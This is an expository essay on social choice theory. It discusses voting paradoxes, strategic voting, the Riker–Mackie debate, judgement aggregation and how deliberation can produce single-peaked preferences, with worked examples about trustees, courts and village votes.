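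Most of the argument has been about independence, which the Borda count violates. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, adapts an example of Mackie's in which nine people at a reception must share one drink. Five from the Business School rank beer first and coffee second, followed by water, tea, milk and pop. Four lawyers put coffee first and beer second and rank the rest the same way. Beer wins the Borda count by 41 to 40. Four teetotal theologians then replace the lawyers, with coffee first and beer last. Five of the nine still prefer beer to coffee, but coffee now wins by 40 to 25.

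Mackie thinks this reversal is sensible, and he cites experiments in which almost all the subjects rejected independence. The theologians do seem to have more at stake. But Dowding adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the menu. The Business School ranks all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them below beer. Beer now wins by 61 to 56, though the theologians still can't drink it. The Borda count depends on how many drinks each voter ranks between beer and coffee, which is a poor measure of how much anyone cares. An organiser who wants beer to win can change that number by adding drinks to the menu.

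### False rankings that pay

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voters sometimes have a reason to misreport their rankings. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every combination of rankings and, without using chance, always picks exactly one winner from three or more options that are each capable of winning. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favorite always wins, there is some combination of true rankings under which a voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a false one.

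Under plurality rule in the 100-voter example, L wins although M's 25 supporters like L least. Suppose that ties go to L and that five of these supporters have already decided to vote for R, which ties R with L at 40. If a sixth also votes for R, R wins, and that voter gets her second choice instead of her last. Under the runoff rule, L's supporters have a reason to misreport their preferences, because honest ballots elect R, whom they like least. If eight of them put M first, L has 32 first choices, M has 33 and R has 35. L drops out, and M beats R by 65 to 35. Someone reading only the first-round figures would think L was the least popular candidate.

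Under the Borda count, no group of like-minded voters in this profile can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. At the reception, however, the theologians can do so by reversing their order for the alcoholic drinks. If they put vodka sixth and beer last, beer's total drops to 45 and coffee wins with 56. Drawing one ballot at random and following it would remove every motive to lie, but few people would want to choose a government that way.

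### Riker's inference

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from these theorems that "what the people want" does not refer to anything. He therefore rejected populism, by which he meant the view that voting reveals what the people want and that their wishes should become policy. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes his verdict that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

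Riker combined two arguments that are better kept separate, as they are in *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014), a review of the research he inspired. The first is that election results are ambiguous. If L, M and R can each win from the same ballots under a defensible rule, the winner reflects the choice of rule as well as the voters' preferences, and there is no independent way to check which rule gives the right result. The second is that results are unstable. In a cycle, a majority prefers another option to whichever one wins, so the outcome may show only who set the order of the votes.

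Strategic voting adds to both problems because an observer cannot tell which ballots are honest. Riker held that unmanipulated results are therefore meaningless too, since nobody can tell them from manipulated ones. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes and attacks this argument, which is a bad inference. Dowding compares it to a man who doesn't catch what his wife has just said and concludes that he can never know what she says. Dowding also reports Mackie's point that both a manipulator and a historian who claims to have caught one need a good idea of what other people prefer.

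Dowding defends a more careful reading of Riker, on which an "arbitrary" result is one that doesn't represent a unique collective preference, not one that is random or unpredictable. Riker thought democracy could do without such a preference. He valued elections because they let voters remove officials, and because the fear of removal restrains those in power.

### Replies to Riker

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that a populist need not define the people's will as whatever a voting rule produces. As Mackie summarises their view, the people's will can be an independent standard for judging whether a result is correct, with votes as imperfect evidence of it. Such evidence may be useful even when it only narrows the answer to a few options.

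This reply resolves some of the ambiguity. If the candidates differ in how well they would serve everyone, and the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold for every comparison of two candidates, the ranking most likely to be right is the one that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons on the ballots. In the 100-voter example that is M, R, L, which agrees with 185 of the 300 comparisons, while the best ranking with L on top agrees with only 145. So if the votes are judgements, plurality rule elects L even though the ballots are stronger evidence for M. In the trustees' cycle, however, three different rankings each agree with five of the nine comparisons, so the evidence does not favour any of the options. Where votes express wants, there may be no correct answer. Mackie adds that a follower of Riker could accept that an independent standard exists but deny that any voting rule finds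 it.

Mackie replies in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles and successful manipulation hardly ever occur. Riker and his followers had collected historical cases of both. A famous one is the Powell amendment of 1956, which would have withheld federal money for school buildings from segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought one majority had preferred the original bill to no bill, another had preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third had preferred no bill to the amended one. Mackie denies that there was a cycle. He says the same of the Wilmot Proviso, an attempt in the 1840s to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico. He also notes that in both debates members openly told their colleagues they were voting strategically.

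Dowding, who disagrees with much of Mackie's theory, calls this historical work the best part of the book. He reports that critics say the Rochester school surveyed almost 3,000 years of politics and produced only a dozen or so examples of a manipulated agenda, and that in each one Mackie finds either no manipulation or very weak evidence for it. This seriously undermines the claim that manipulation is everywhere. It is weaker evidence that cycles are rare, because legislators usually vote on only a few of the possible pairs of options, and the record would not show a cycle among the rest.

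In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Nicholas Miller (1983) accepts that cycles are common and argues that they are good for democracy. He starts from the pluralist idea that a democracy is safer when its divisions cut across one another, so that people who oppose each other over religion may be allies over wages. People in such a society rank the options in many different ways, which makes cycles likely. With a cycle, today's losers can hope to win tomorrow on the same issue, so they have a reason to accept defeat peacefully. Grofman and Uhlaner describe this as unstable outcomes supporting a stable system, in which people are willing to accept the rules of the game.

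Mackie objects that if majority rule could really produce any outcome, extreme minorities would sometimes win, and people would resent this far more than they enjoyed the prospect of a turn. But if outcomes stay near the centre, most minorities never get a turn. He also shows that coalitions can change without any cycle. If five voters are positioned like the five dots on a die, the one in the centre can form a majority with any two of the other four. All six possible coalitions of this kind would choose the centre voter's position. Miller's argument may explain why losers put up with majority rule, but it doesn't show that a particular result represents what the majority wants, because in a cycle some majority always prefers another option.

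### How often majorities cycle

For a long time, the usual estimates of how often cycles occur assumed that all rankings were equally likely, which makes cycles look common. Three voters ranking three options can produce 6<sup>3</sup>, or 216, profiles, of which 12, or 5.6 per cent, contain cycles. With very many voters, the figure is 8.8 per cent for three options, about 25 per cent for five and about 49 per cent for ten.

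The large-electorate figure for three options can be derived from the chance that one option, A, beats both B and C. Each voter gets a mark of +1 for preferring A to B or −1 for preferring B to A, and a second mark for A against C in the same way. The two marks agree when the voter ranks A first or last, and disagree when A is in the middle. Each position has probability one third, so the correlation between the marks is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. In a large electorate, the totals of the two marks are approximately normal with the same correlation, so the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Each of the three options has this chance of being the Condorcet winner, and only one can be, so the chance that one exists is three times this, or about 0.912.

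The calculation depends on every contest being a tie on average, so luck alone decides it. Suppose instead that each voter has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B. Among a million independent voters, A's expected lead is 20,000 votes and the typical random swing in that lead is about 1,000, so luck will practically never reverse the result. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model with this kind of tilt. The model has one reference ranking, and any other ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to reach it. If each swap makes a ranking just 4 per cent less likely, the top option in the reference ranking has a 51 per cent chance of being ranked above the second on any one ballot, and in a large enough electorate it is almost certain to be the Condorcet winner.

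Mackie slightly overstates the case in concluding that even the smallest departure from equally likely rankings makes cycles rarer as the electorate grows. If the departure makes each of the trustees' three rankings one percentage point more likely, each link of the cycle has 51 per cent support, and in a large electorate a cycle becomes nearly certain. Chance has little effect in a large electorate, so whether a cycle occurs depends on the pattern of people's preferences, which can be learned only by observation.

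Ranked ballots from real elections now provide a good deal of observation, and Todd and Volić have brought much of it together.

| Ballots | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland, council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 |

In the three sets of public elections, fewer than 1 per cent of contests lacked a Condorcet winner. The online polls lacked one much more often, probably in part because they are small. Ties between options can also leave a poll without a winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broader mixture that includes Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities. Overall, one option beat every other outright in 86 per cent of these, but in only 37 per cent of the city rankings.

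The two American exceptions were extremely close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Robin Wonsley Worlobah led Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab led Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon led Worlobah by 73. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that this cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates. In the Oakland election, Mike Hutchinson won the runoff, but Pecolia Manigo would have beaten him by 46 votes if the third candidate, Nick Resnick, had not run.

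Different rules also agree more often on real ballots than on invented ones. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), the runoff winner was almost always the Condorcet winner. Burlington and Alaska's August 2022 special election for Congress were exceptions. In Alaska, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten each rival one to one, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

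All this evidence comes from choices among a short list of candidates, but Ingham points out that many political decisions involve far more options. Legislators setting a budget, for example, choose from a practically unlimited number of possible divisions. Suppose the trustees may divide the legacy between the roof, the piano and the bank. Each has an ideal division and likes others less the further they are from it. Two of the shares fix the third, so each division is a point in a plane, and the three ideals will normally form a triangle. If a division is not on the side joining Ada's ideal to Ben's, both of them would prefer the nearest point on that side. The same is true of the other two pairs. No point is on all three sides at once, so for every division there is another that a majority would prefer.

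Adding voters does not remove the difficulty. Ingham cites theorems showing that when options differ along several dimensions and people like compromises, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and that a tiny change in preferences is enough to eliminate one. Mackie's five voters, arranged like the dots on a die, are a rare case in which the centre is a Condorcet winner. If one corner voter moves slightly off the diagonal, some majority will prefer a point just beside the centre.

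Mackie replies that the resulting cycles hardly matter, because they stay close to the centre. In experiments on committees with no Condorcet winner, 93 per cent of outcomes fell in the uncovered set, the options that beat each rival either directly or by beating something that beats it. This set is usually small and central when there are many voters and their ideals cluster. Ingham answers that Mackie has confused two senses of cycling. A committee can settle on one policy and stay there, as these committees did, while a majority of its members would still prefer another. Mackie seems right that majority rule rarely leads to extreme or chaotic results, and Ingham seems right that the policy it settles on may still not be what most people want. Mackie also concedes that when the only question is how to divide a sum of money, the uncovered set is about as large as the whole range of members'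 ideals, so it hardly confines outcomes to the centre.

### What survives of Riker's case

Riker was wrong that all results are meaningless. In the 100-voter example, 60 voters prefer M to L and 65 prefer M to R, whichever rule officials use to pick the winner. But the ballots do not support the claim that the voters wanted L, or that they wanted R. A claim about what "the people" chose from three or more options needs a reason for using a particular rule as well as a count of the votes. The reason hardly matters when one option beats all the others and the common rules make it the winner, as they do in most large public elections with ranked ballots. When the rules produce different winners, as in Burlington, the claim partly reflects the choice of rule.

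Instability remains a problem for decisions with several dimensions, such as budgets and tax schedules, and for contests close enough that a few dozen votes can create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a budget debate, a majority may prefer a new plan to last year's even though no plan would beat every alternative.

Riker's alternative has these problems too. If L is the sitting mayor in the 100-voter example, 60 voters would rather have either challenger, yet L stays in office under plurality rule. Ingham adds a case in which anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do, and all of them hold the same unpopular views. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will do the same things. To explain why this is undemocratic, Riker would have to say that policy does not depend on what the citizens want, but he had argued that the phrase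 "what the citizens want" is meaningless.

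## What is lost when linked questions are counted separately

Each vote discussed so far settled one question, even when it offered several options. Groups often have to answer several related questions at once. A court rules on both the facts and the verdict, and a political party sets both its tax and spending policies. A person's answers usually fit together, and how they fit is part of what she thinks. Counting the votes on each question separately can lose the connection between her answers.

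### A court that contradicts itself

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly. But if the court goes by the majority on each question, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that it can arise without any legal doctrine, and called the general problem the discursive dilemma. The problem led to the theory of judgement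 aggregation, which studies how to combine people's yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions.

The contradiction arises because different judges make up each majority. Any two majorities in a group share at least one member, so they cannot accept two propositions that contradict each other, since that member would have to believe both. Three majorities may have no member in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that majority votes can contradict one another only if the agenda includes three or more propositions that cannot all be true, but the rest could be if any one were dropped. Here the three are that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable.

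A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard works and everyone can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the conditions separately would lead the group to approve it.

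### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge p, q, "p and q", and the negations of these. Each person must accept every proposition or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). She must also accept any proposition on the list that follows from others she accepts (deductive closure). The group's answers must meet the same three standards.

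The theorem then sets three conditions on the rule. Two carry over from May's theorem. Universal domain requires the rule to handle every possible combination of such answers, and anonymity requires it to treat members alike. The third, systematicity, requires the group's answer on a proposition to depend only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed answers.

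The court's table is enough to prove this for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that "p and q" is false, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to reject p, reject q and accept "p and q", which is also a contradiction.

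The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their numbers of supporters stay equal. In an even group, half the members can accept "p and q" and half reject it, and the rule must then accept both the proposition and its negation, or neither. The proof does not depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule or a unanimity rule cannot meet all the requirements either.

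Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. It resembles the independence condition in Arrow's theorem but is stronger, because it also forbids a court to treat its verdict differently from its findings. Some groups can give up universal domain instead. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority's answers match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. The three judges cannot form such a line, because each of them disagrees with both colleagues on one question. Whoever stood in the middle would be between two people who gave the opposite answer to that question.

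### Winning the election and losing every issue

Elections between parties raise a related problem. Suppose two parties, X and Y, disagree about taxes, schools and roads. The table shows which party each of five voters agrees with on each issue. Each voter votes for the party she agrees with on more issues.

| | Taxes | Schools | Roads | Party vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
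| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

Party X can beat party Y by three votes to two even though, on each issue, three of the five voters prefer Y's position. A newspaper that took the result as majority support for X's policies would be wrong about all of them. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 and called it the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties.

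If the voters decide each issue directly instead, Y's position wins all three votes, but Voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose two of them. Most voters therefore lose on most issues, a result known as Anscombe's paradox after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it, also in 1976. In a household example from Plus magazine, five people vote separately on whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. Each proposal fails by three votes to two, but three of the five people, Ali, Bob and Carla, each lose two of the three votes.

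The five voters in the table would again choose X's whole programme over Y's by three to two. Laffond and Laine (2009) describe the Ostrogorski paradox as a case where majorities on separate issues produce a package that a majority would reject.

It isn't obvious which result represents these voters better. Voting issue by issue counts every answer, and nine of the 15 answers in the table favour Y. The party vote counts each person once, so it gives Voter 1's narrow preference for X the same weight as Voter 4's complete agreement with Y, and loses some information about how strongly voters prefer each party. But Y's programme gives two voters everything they want and the other three only a third of it, which many people would think unfair. The example also assumes that every voter cares equally about all three issues. If Voter 1 cared mainly about roads, she would vote for Y, and Y would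 win the election too.

Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote across the issues. The paradox requires more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues, which puts more than a quarter of all the answers on the losing side. Carl Wagner published this result in 1983 as the rule of three-fourths. In the table, the winning sides average only 60 per cent.

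### A package nobody voted for

Suppose the village hall receives another legacy, and the trustees vote yes or no on three purchases.

| | Windows | Piano | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

All three purchases pass, although nobody voted for all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named this problem in *The paradox of multiple elections* and showed that the winning combination can receive fewer votes than any other. Suppose eleven people vote on four measures. Eight of them say yes to three measures and no to one, with two of the eight opposing each measure, and the other three people say no to everything. All four measures pass by six votes to five, but no ballot supports all four, and the most common ballot rejects them all. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*,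 proved that even the combinations closest to the winner may receive no votes.

The trustees' earlier majority cycle has the same pattern. Suppose we ask each trustee whether the roof is better than the piano, the piano better than the bank, and the bank better than the roof. With the rankings that produced the cycle, Ada answers yes, yes, no; Ben answers yes, no, yes; and Cleo answers no, yes, yes. A majority answers yes to each question, but no consistent person could answer yes to all three. Arrow's theorem, at least for rankings without ties, is a special case of a more general theorem about judgements.

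In a related paper on divided government, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots cast in Los Angeles County on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter chose the winning side on all 28. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, far more than the number of ballots, so most combinations must receive no votes, which makes the result less surprising.

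Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6 per cent of them had voted that way, making it the fifth most popular of the eight possible combinations. Twenty-six per cent had voted for all three measures and 25 per cent against all three. The paper also reports that in 1993 the United States House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both.

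A package that nobody voted for may still be a good compromise. Brams and colleagues show that separate votes work like a points system. A package gets one point for every answer it shares with a ballot and loses one for every answer that differs, and the package with the most points wins. Buying all three things gets one point from each trustee, for a total of 3. Ada's favourite package gets 3 from her but loses 1 from each of the others, for a total of 1. If the trustees care only about how many of their answers a package includes, they have little reason to complain about the result.

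### When one answer depends on another

Now suppose the legacy will pay for any two of the purchases, but buying all three would put the hall into debt, which every trustee thinks is the worst possible outcome. Their favourite packages are the same as before, so if they vote for those packages, they cast the same ballots and buy all three.

Theorists call preferences like these non-separable, because what a person wants on one question depends on the result of another. Ada wants the hall to buy a piano if its only other purchase is the windows, but not if it also buys the heating. She votes on the piano separately, so she cannot include this condition in her answer. Scoring the piano out of 100 would not help either, because its value to her depends on the other results.

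She could try to guess those results. If she expects the other two to vote for their favourites, she can prevent the debt by voting against the piano. But if Ada votes only for the windows, Ben only for the heating and Cleo only for the piano, each purchase gets one vote and the hall buys nothing. Each ballot would be sensible given what the voter expected, but the result would make it look as if the village wanted none of the purchases.

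Brams and colleagues give the case of a legislator who would accept a whole set of amendments or none of them, but nothing in between. If she votes for every amendment, she does nothing to help her second choice, passing none. Three yes-or-no questions allow only eight ballots, though a voter could rank the eight possible outcomes in 40,320 ways. Probably nobody holds most of those rankings, but voters using separate ballots cannot express even simple, common ones such as "both or neither".

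### Four ways out

A court can vote on the premises and let the verdict follow from them. In the example, it then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. Under the same method, the employees would have to give up their pay rise, although none of them thinks they should. Voting on premises also gives judges a reason to lie. Judge 2 thinks there was a valid contract but no breach. If he says there was no contract, the court rejects that premise by two to one, and the defendant escapes liability, as Judge 2 thinks he should.

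If the court votes only on the verdict, it respects the majority's view of liability but cannot give reasons. The losing side will want to know whether there was no contract or no breach, but one majority of the judges thinks there was a contract and a different majority thinks there was a breach. Later courts will learn nothing from the decision about how to treat similar contracts. Voting this way may be acceptable for a group that only needs to act, and it lets people who would never agree on reasons settle what to do.

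The two procedures also make different mistakes. Suppose that the defendant really is liable and that each of three judges independently has a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise. Voting on the premises gives the right verdict with probability 0.61, and voting on the verdict does so with probability 0.485. With 101 judges, voting on the premises is almost certain to give the right verdict, but the probability for voting on the verdict falls to 0.42. A single judge gets both premises right only 49 per cent of the time, so adding judges makes a majority vote on the verdict less reliable, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies. But if there was a contract and no breach, three judges voting on the premises wrongly find the defendant liable with probability 0.17, compared with 0.11 if they vote on the verdict.

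A group can instead take its questions in a fixed order and keep each majority decision unless it conflicts with earlier ones. If the court starts with liability, it finds none. If it then finds that the contract was valid, it must also find that there was no breach, although two judges think there was. If it considers the breach before the contract, it must find that there was no valid contract. The order therefore determines which majority view is overruled, and it often depends on when the questions come up. List and Pettit describe a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier promises may already commit it to an answer, whatever its members now think of the cuts.

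Voting on the questions in sequence helps with non-separable preferences, because people know the earlier results when they vote on later questions. If the trustees vote honestly on the windows, then the piano and then the heating, the first two pass and everyone rejects the heating to avoid the debt, which gives Ada her favourite package. But if the chair puts the windows last, Cleo gets her favourite, and if the piano comes last, Ben gets his.

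The remaining option is to have voters choose among whole packages. The trustees could then say that buying everything would be worst, if the ballot lets them do more than name one favourite. If they name only favourites, three packages get one vote each. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many packages as they like, or rank them and use the Borda count. Choosing among packages becomes unmanageable with many questions, and nobody could rank the 268 million packages in the California vote. Officials would have to draw up a shortlist, which might leave out the package voters wanted most. Majorities can also cycle among packages, as they can among candidates.

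Courts can apply the same idea to judgements by choosing the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' own. In the example, this rule produces a three-way tie. Finding a contract, a breach and liability differs from the judges' answers in four places, as does finding only a contract or only a breach, while rejecting everything differs in five. The result also depends on which questions the court lists. If the court also asked whether the defendant owes damages, and the judges all agreed that he does exactly when he is liable, the rule would in effect count the verdict twice. Finding him liable would then give six differences and each of the other two leading sets only five, so he would escape liability.

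A group might average its members' probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no answers. If the judges are certain of their answers, the averages are 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for liability, which are consistent as probabilities. But the court still has to reach a verdict, and if it accepts whatever is more likely than not, it will again find a contract and a breach but no liability. Averaging also changes how the questions are related. For each judge, the probability of liability equals the probability of a contract times the probability of a breach, as it should if the two are independent. For the group, that product is 4/9, not 1/3, so the group's probabilities imply that the two are connected, although no judge's do.

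### Who decides which majority to overrule

Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose must sometimes depart from majority opinion. Such a group makes promises and gives reasons, and other people rely on both. If it follows the majority on every question, it will sooner or later accept claims that contradict each other or commit to actions it cannot carry out together. To stay coherent, the group has to let some of its judgements follow from others, even when most members disagree with the result. Pettit calls this the "collectivization of reason". He later described groups that reason this way as having minds of their own.

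This is persuasive for courts, parties and charities, which have to act on their decisions and answer for them. But it makes the group's view reflect its members' opinions less accurately. If the employees decide by voting on each premise, the company will hold that the danger is serious, that the guard works, that everyone can bear the loss, and that the sacrifice is therefore worth making. No employee believes all of this, and none accepts the conclusion. According to List, a group can allow every combination of opinions, follow the majority on each question, or hold coherent views, and it can do any two of these but not all three.

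One objection is that somebody has to choose which majority to overrule. In the court, overruling the majority on liability produces Judge 1's answers, overruling it on the breach produces Judge 2's, and overruling it on the contract produces Judge 3's. Whoever chooses the remedy therefore chooses which judge's answers the court adopts. If the judges voted on the remedy, each would presumably choose the one that matched his own answers, and the vote would be tied three ways.

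List and Pettit accept that nothing in the propositions makes some of them premises and others conclusions. One employee may start from the three conditions and work out whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. Another may be surer that the sacrifice is a mistake than she is of any condition, and infer that one of the conditions must be false. List and Pettit suggest that a group could appoint someone to resolve conflicts between its members' votes, subject to appeal, much as company directors decide on behalf of shareholders who can revolt. But this person would have the most freedom when the votes conflict, which is when members have the most reason to keep watch.

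The objection is weaker when a group settles its procedure before anyone knows how the votes will fall, because it is then hard to choose a procedure to get a particular result. Courts come close to this, since legal doctrine already establishes which findings determine liability. Electorates rarely have a procedure settled in advance. Suppose voters in three separate referendums approve lower taxes, higher spending and a balanced budget, and the government cannot deliver all three. Ministers will have to abandon one, and the ballots do not show which one the voters would rather lose. Whichever they abandon, they can truthfully say that each of the other two won a majority.

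## How discussion before a vote changes what is counted

If the voters in those three referendums had met first, somebody would probably have pointed out that no government can cut taxes, spend more and balance its budget at the same time. Some voters might then have changed their minds, or at least said which of the three they would give up. The voting rules described so far take votes as given. Deliberative democrats think more depends on what happens before the count, when people give one another reasons.

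List defines deliberation as a procedure, usually before a decision, that aims at substantive, balanced and civil discussion. People discuss the options and their reasons for preferring them, hear different points of view, and treat one another with respect. The definition leaves open whether they agree in the end, which is sensible because very few organisations decide everything by consensus. List gives the Quakers as an example of one that does.

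### Two reasons to talk first

One argument for discussion is that legitimacy requires more than a vote. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen hold, roughly, that a decision is legitimate only if the people it binds could agree to it in a free discussion among equals. On this view, when Ada and Ben outvote Cleo, they owe her both a fair count and reasons that she could accept as reasons, even if she thinks other reasons outweigh them. If they listen to her, answer her and then vote as they had planned, the roof still wins by two to one, but they have treated Cleo better than if all three had voted by post.

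No real meeting fully satisfies this standard, so its supporters mostly use it to judge which procedures come closer. They still need votes, because discussion has to end at some point and a vote can end it without making the minority pretend to agree. The argument gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but it does not make the tally a better record of what the trustees think.

The other argument for discussion is that it changes preferences in ways that make them easier to count. In the strongest version, which Jon Elster described in "The Market and the Forum" (1986), rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, so nobody would need an aggregation rule. Few theorists rely on this version. David Miller (2003, first published 1992) and John Dryzek and Christian List (2003) defended the more modest claim that people who still disagree after discussion may come to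 share a view of what they disagree about, and that this can be enough to prevent majority cycles.

Discussion can supply some of what a ballot leaves out, such as Ada's idea of using volunteers to mend the roof. Dryzek and List distinguish four ways talking changes minds. People learn facts, notice gaps or contradictions in their own views, reflect on which considerations matter, and come to see the others as people they have to live with. Gerry Mackie is more sceptical. List quotes his remark that public deliberation "seldom seems to change anyone's mind", at least on the issue being discussed, because each opinion is tied to many others and persuasion works slowly and indirectly.

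### Why the middle wins on a single line

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a single line, shared by everyone, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed what this implies for majority voting.

Suppose five villagers must set the hourly fee for hiring the hall, and their favourite fees are £10, £12, £15, £20 and £30. The villagers who favour £15, £20 and £30 all prefer £15 to any lower fee, and those who favour £10, £12 and £15 all prefer it to any higher fee. So £15 beats every alternative by majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The same argument shows that, for any odd number of voters, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle. Majority preferences over the other options do not cycle either.

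If the villagers adopt the median of the fees they name, they also have no reason to lie. The one who wants £20 cannot raise the fee by asking for £50, because the middle figure is still £15, and if she asks for £10 the fee drops to £12. Neither Arrow's theorem nor the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules this out, because both concern rules that must work for every combination of rankings, and here the rankings all fit one line.

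Placing the options on a shared line does not, however, settle which voting rule to use. The 100 voters choosing among L, M and R already had single-peaked preferences, since the candidates run from left to right and nobody ranked M last, yet the winner still depended on the rule. The line does strengthen the case for M, who is the median voter's favourite and so a natural compromise. David Miller suggests that a deliberating group might vary its decision rule to suit the kind of issue. This is attractive if the group picks the rule early, because by the end of a good discussion members will have a fair idea of who wins under each rule and could choose the one that favours their side.

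### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguished agreement on the answer from agreement on what the question is about, which he and others call meta-agreement. One hypothesis is that discussion produces single-peaked preferences in three steps. People first settle on a common issue, such as cost against the environment. They then agree where each option stands on it. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by how close they are to it.

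*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with electricity generation. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last, while someone who cares most about cost ranks them in the reverse order. They disagree about what to build, but both see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness.

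The trustees can escape their cycle this way. After the surveyor's visit, Ada ranks roof, piano, bank; Ben ranks bank, roof, piano; and Cleo ranks piano, bank, roof. Suppose they agree that the real question is how far to favour enjoyment now over security later. The options then form a line, with the piano at one end, the bank at the other, and the roof in between. Ada's and Ben's rankings already fit this line. Cleo's does not, but once she thinks about the choice in these terms, she moves the roof above the bank. The roof now beats each rival by two to one, and all three trustees have kept their first choices.

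If they had seen the dispute as a choice between the building and the people who use it, the bank might have stood in the middle, since saved money could later go to either. Ada would then have moved the bank above the piano, and the bank would have won. If they had put the piano in the middle instead, it would have won. When three people have different favourites but agree on how the options line up, the middle option always wins, so anyone who persuades the others to see the dispute a certain way can decide the result. In the cycle, a chair could also decide the result by choosing the order of the votes, but the others often can't challenge that order as they could an argument.

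Preferences can also become single-peaked without anyone thinking about the issue in this way. List and colleagues point out that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings are single-peaked, the copied rankings will be too.

### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

Exactly single-peaked preferences are rare in practice. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no examples among its profiles of complete rankings without ties. One voter with an unusual ranking can keep a whole group from being single-peaked. Researchers therefore measure how close a group is to single-peaked by finding the ordering of options along a line that fits the most voters, then calculating the share of voters whose rankings fit it.

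This share cannot be very low when there are few options. A ranking fits a line when the last-ranked option is at one end, the next-to-last is at one end of what remains, and so on. With k options, there are two possibilities at each of k − 1 steps, so 2<sup>k−1</sup> of the k! possible rankings fit any given line. Averaged over all possible lines, the same fraction of any group fits, so the best line fits at least that fraction. The minimum is therefore 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. The trustees' cycle is exactly at the minimum, because every line fits exactly two of their three rankings.

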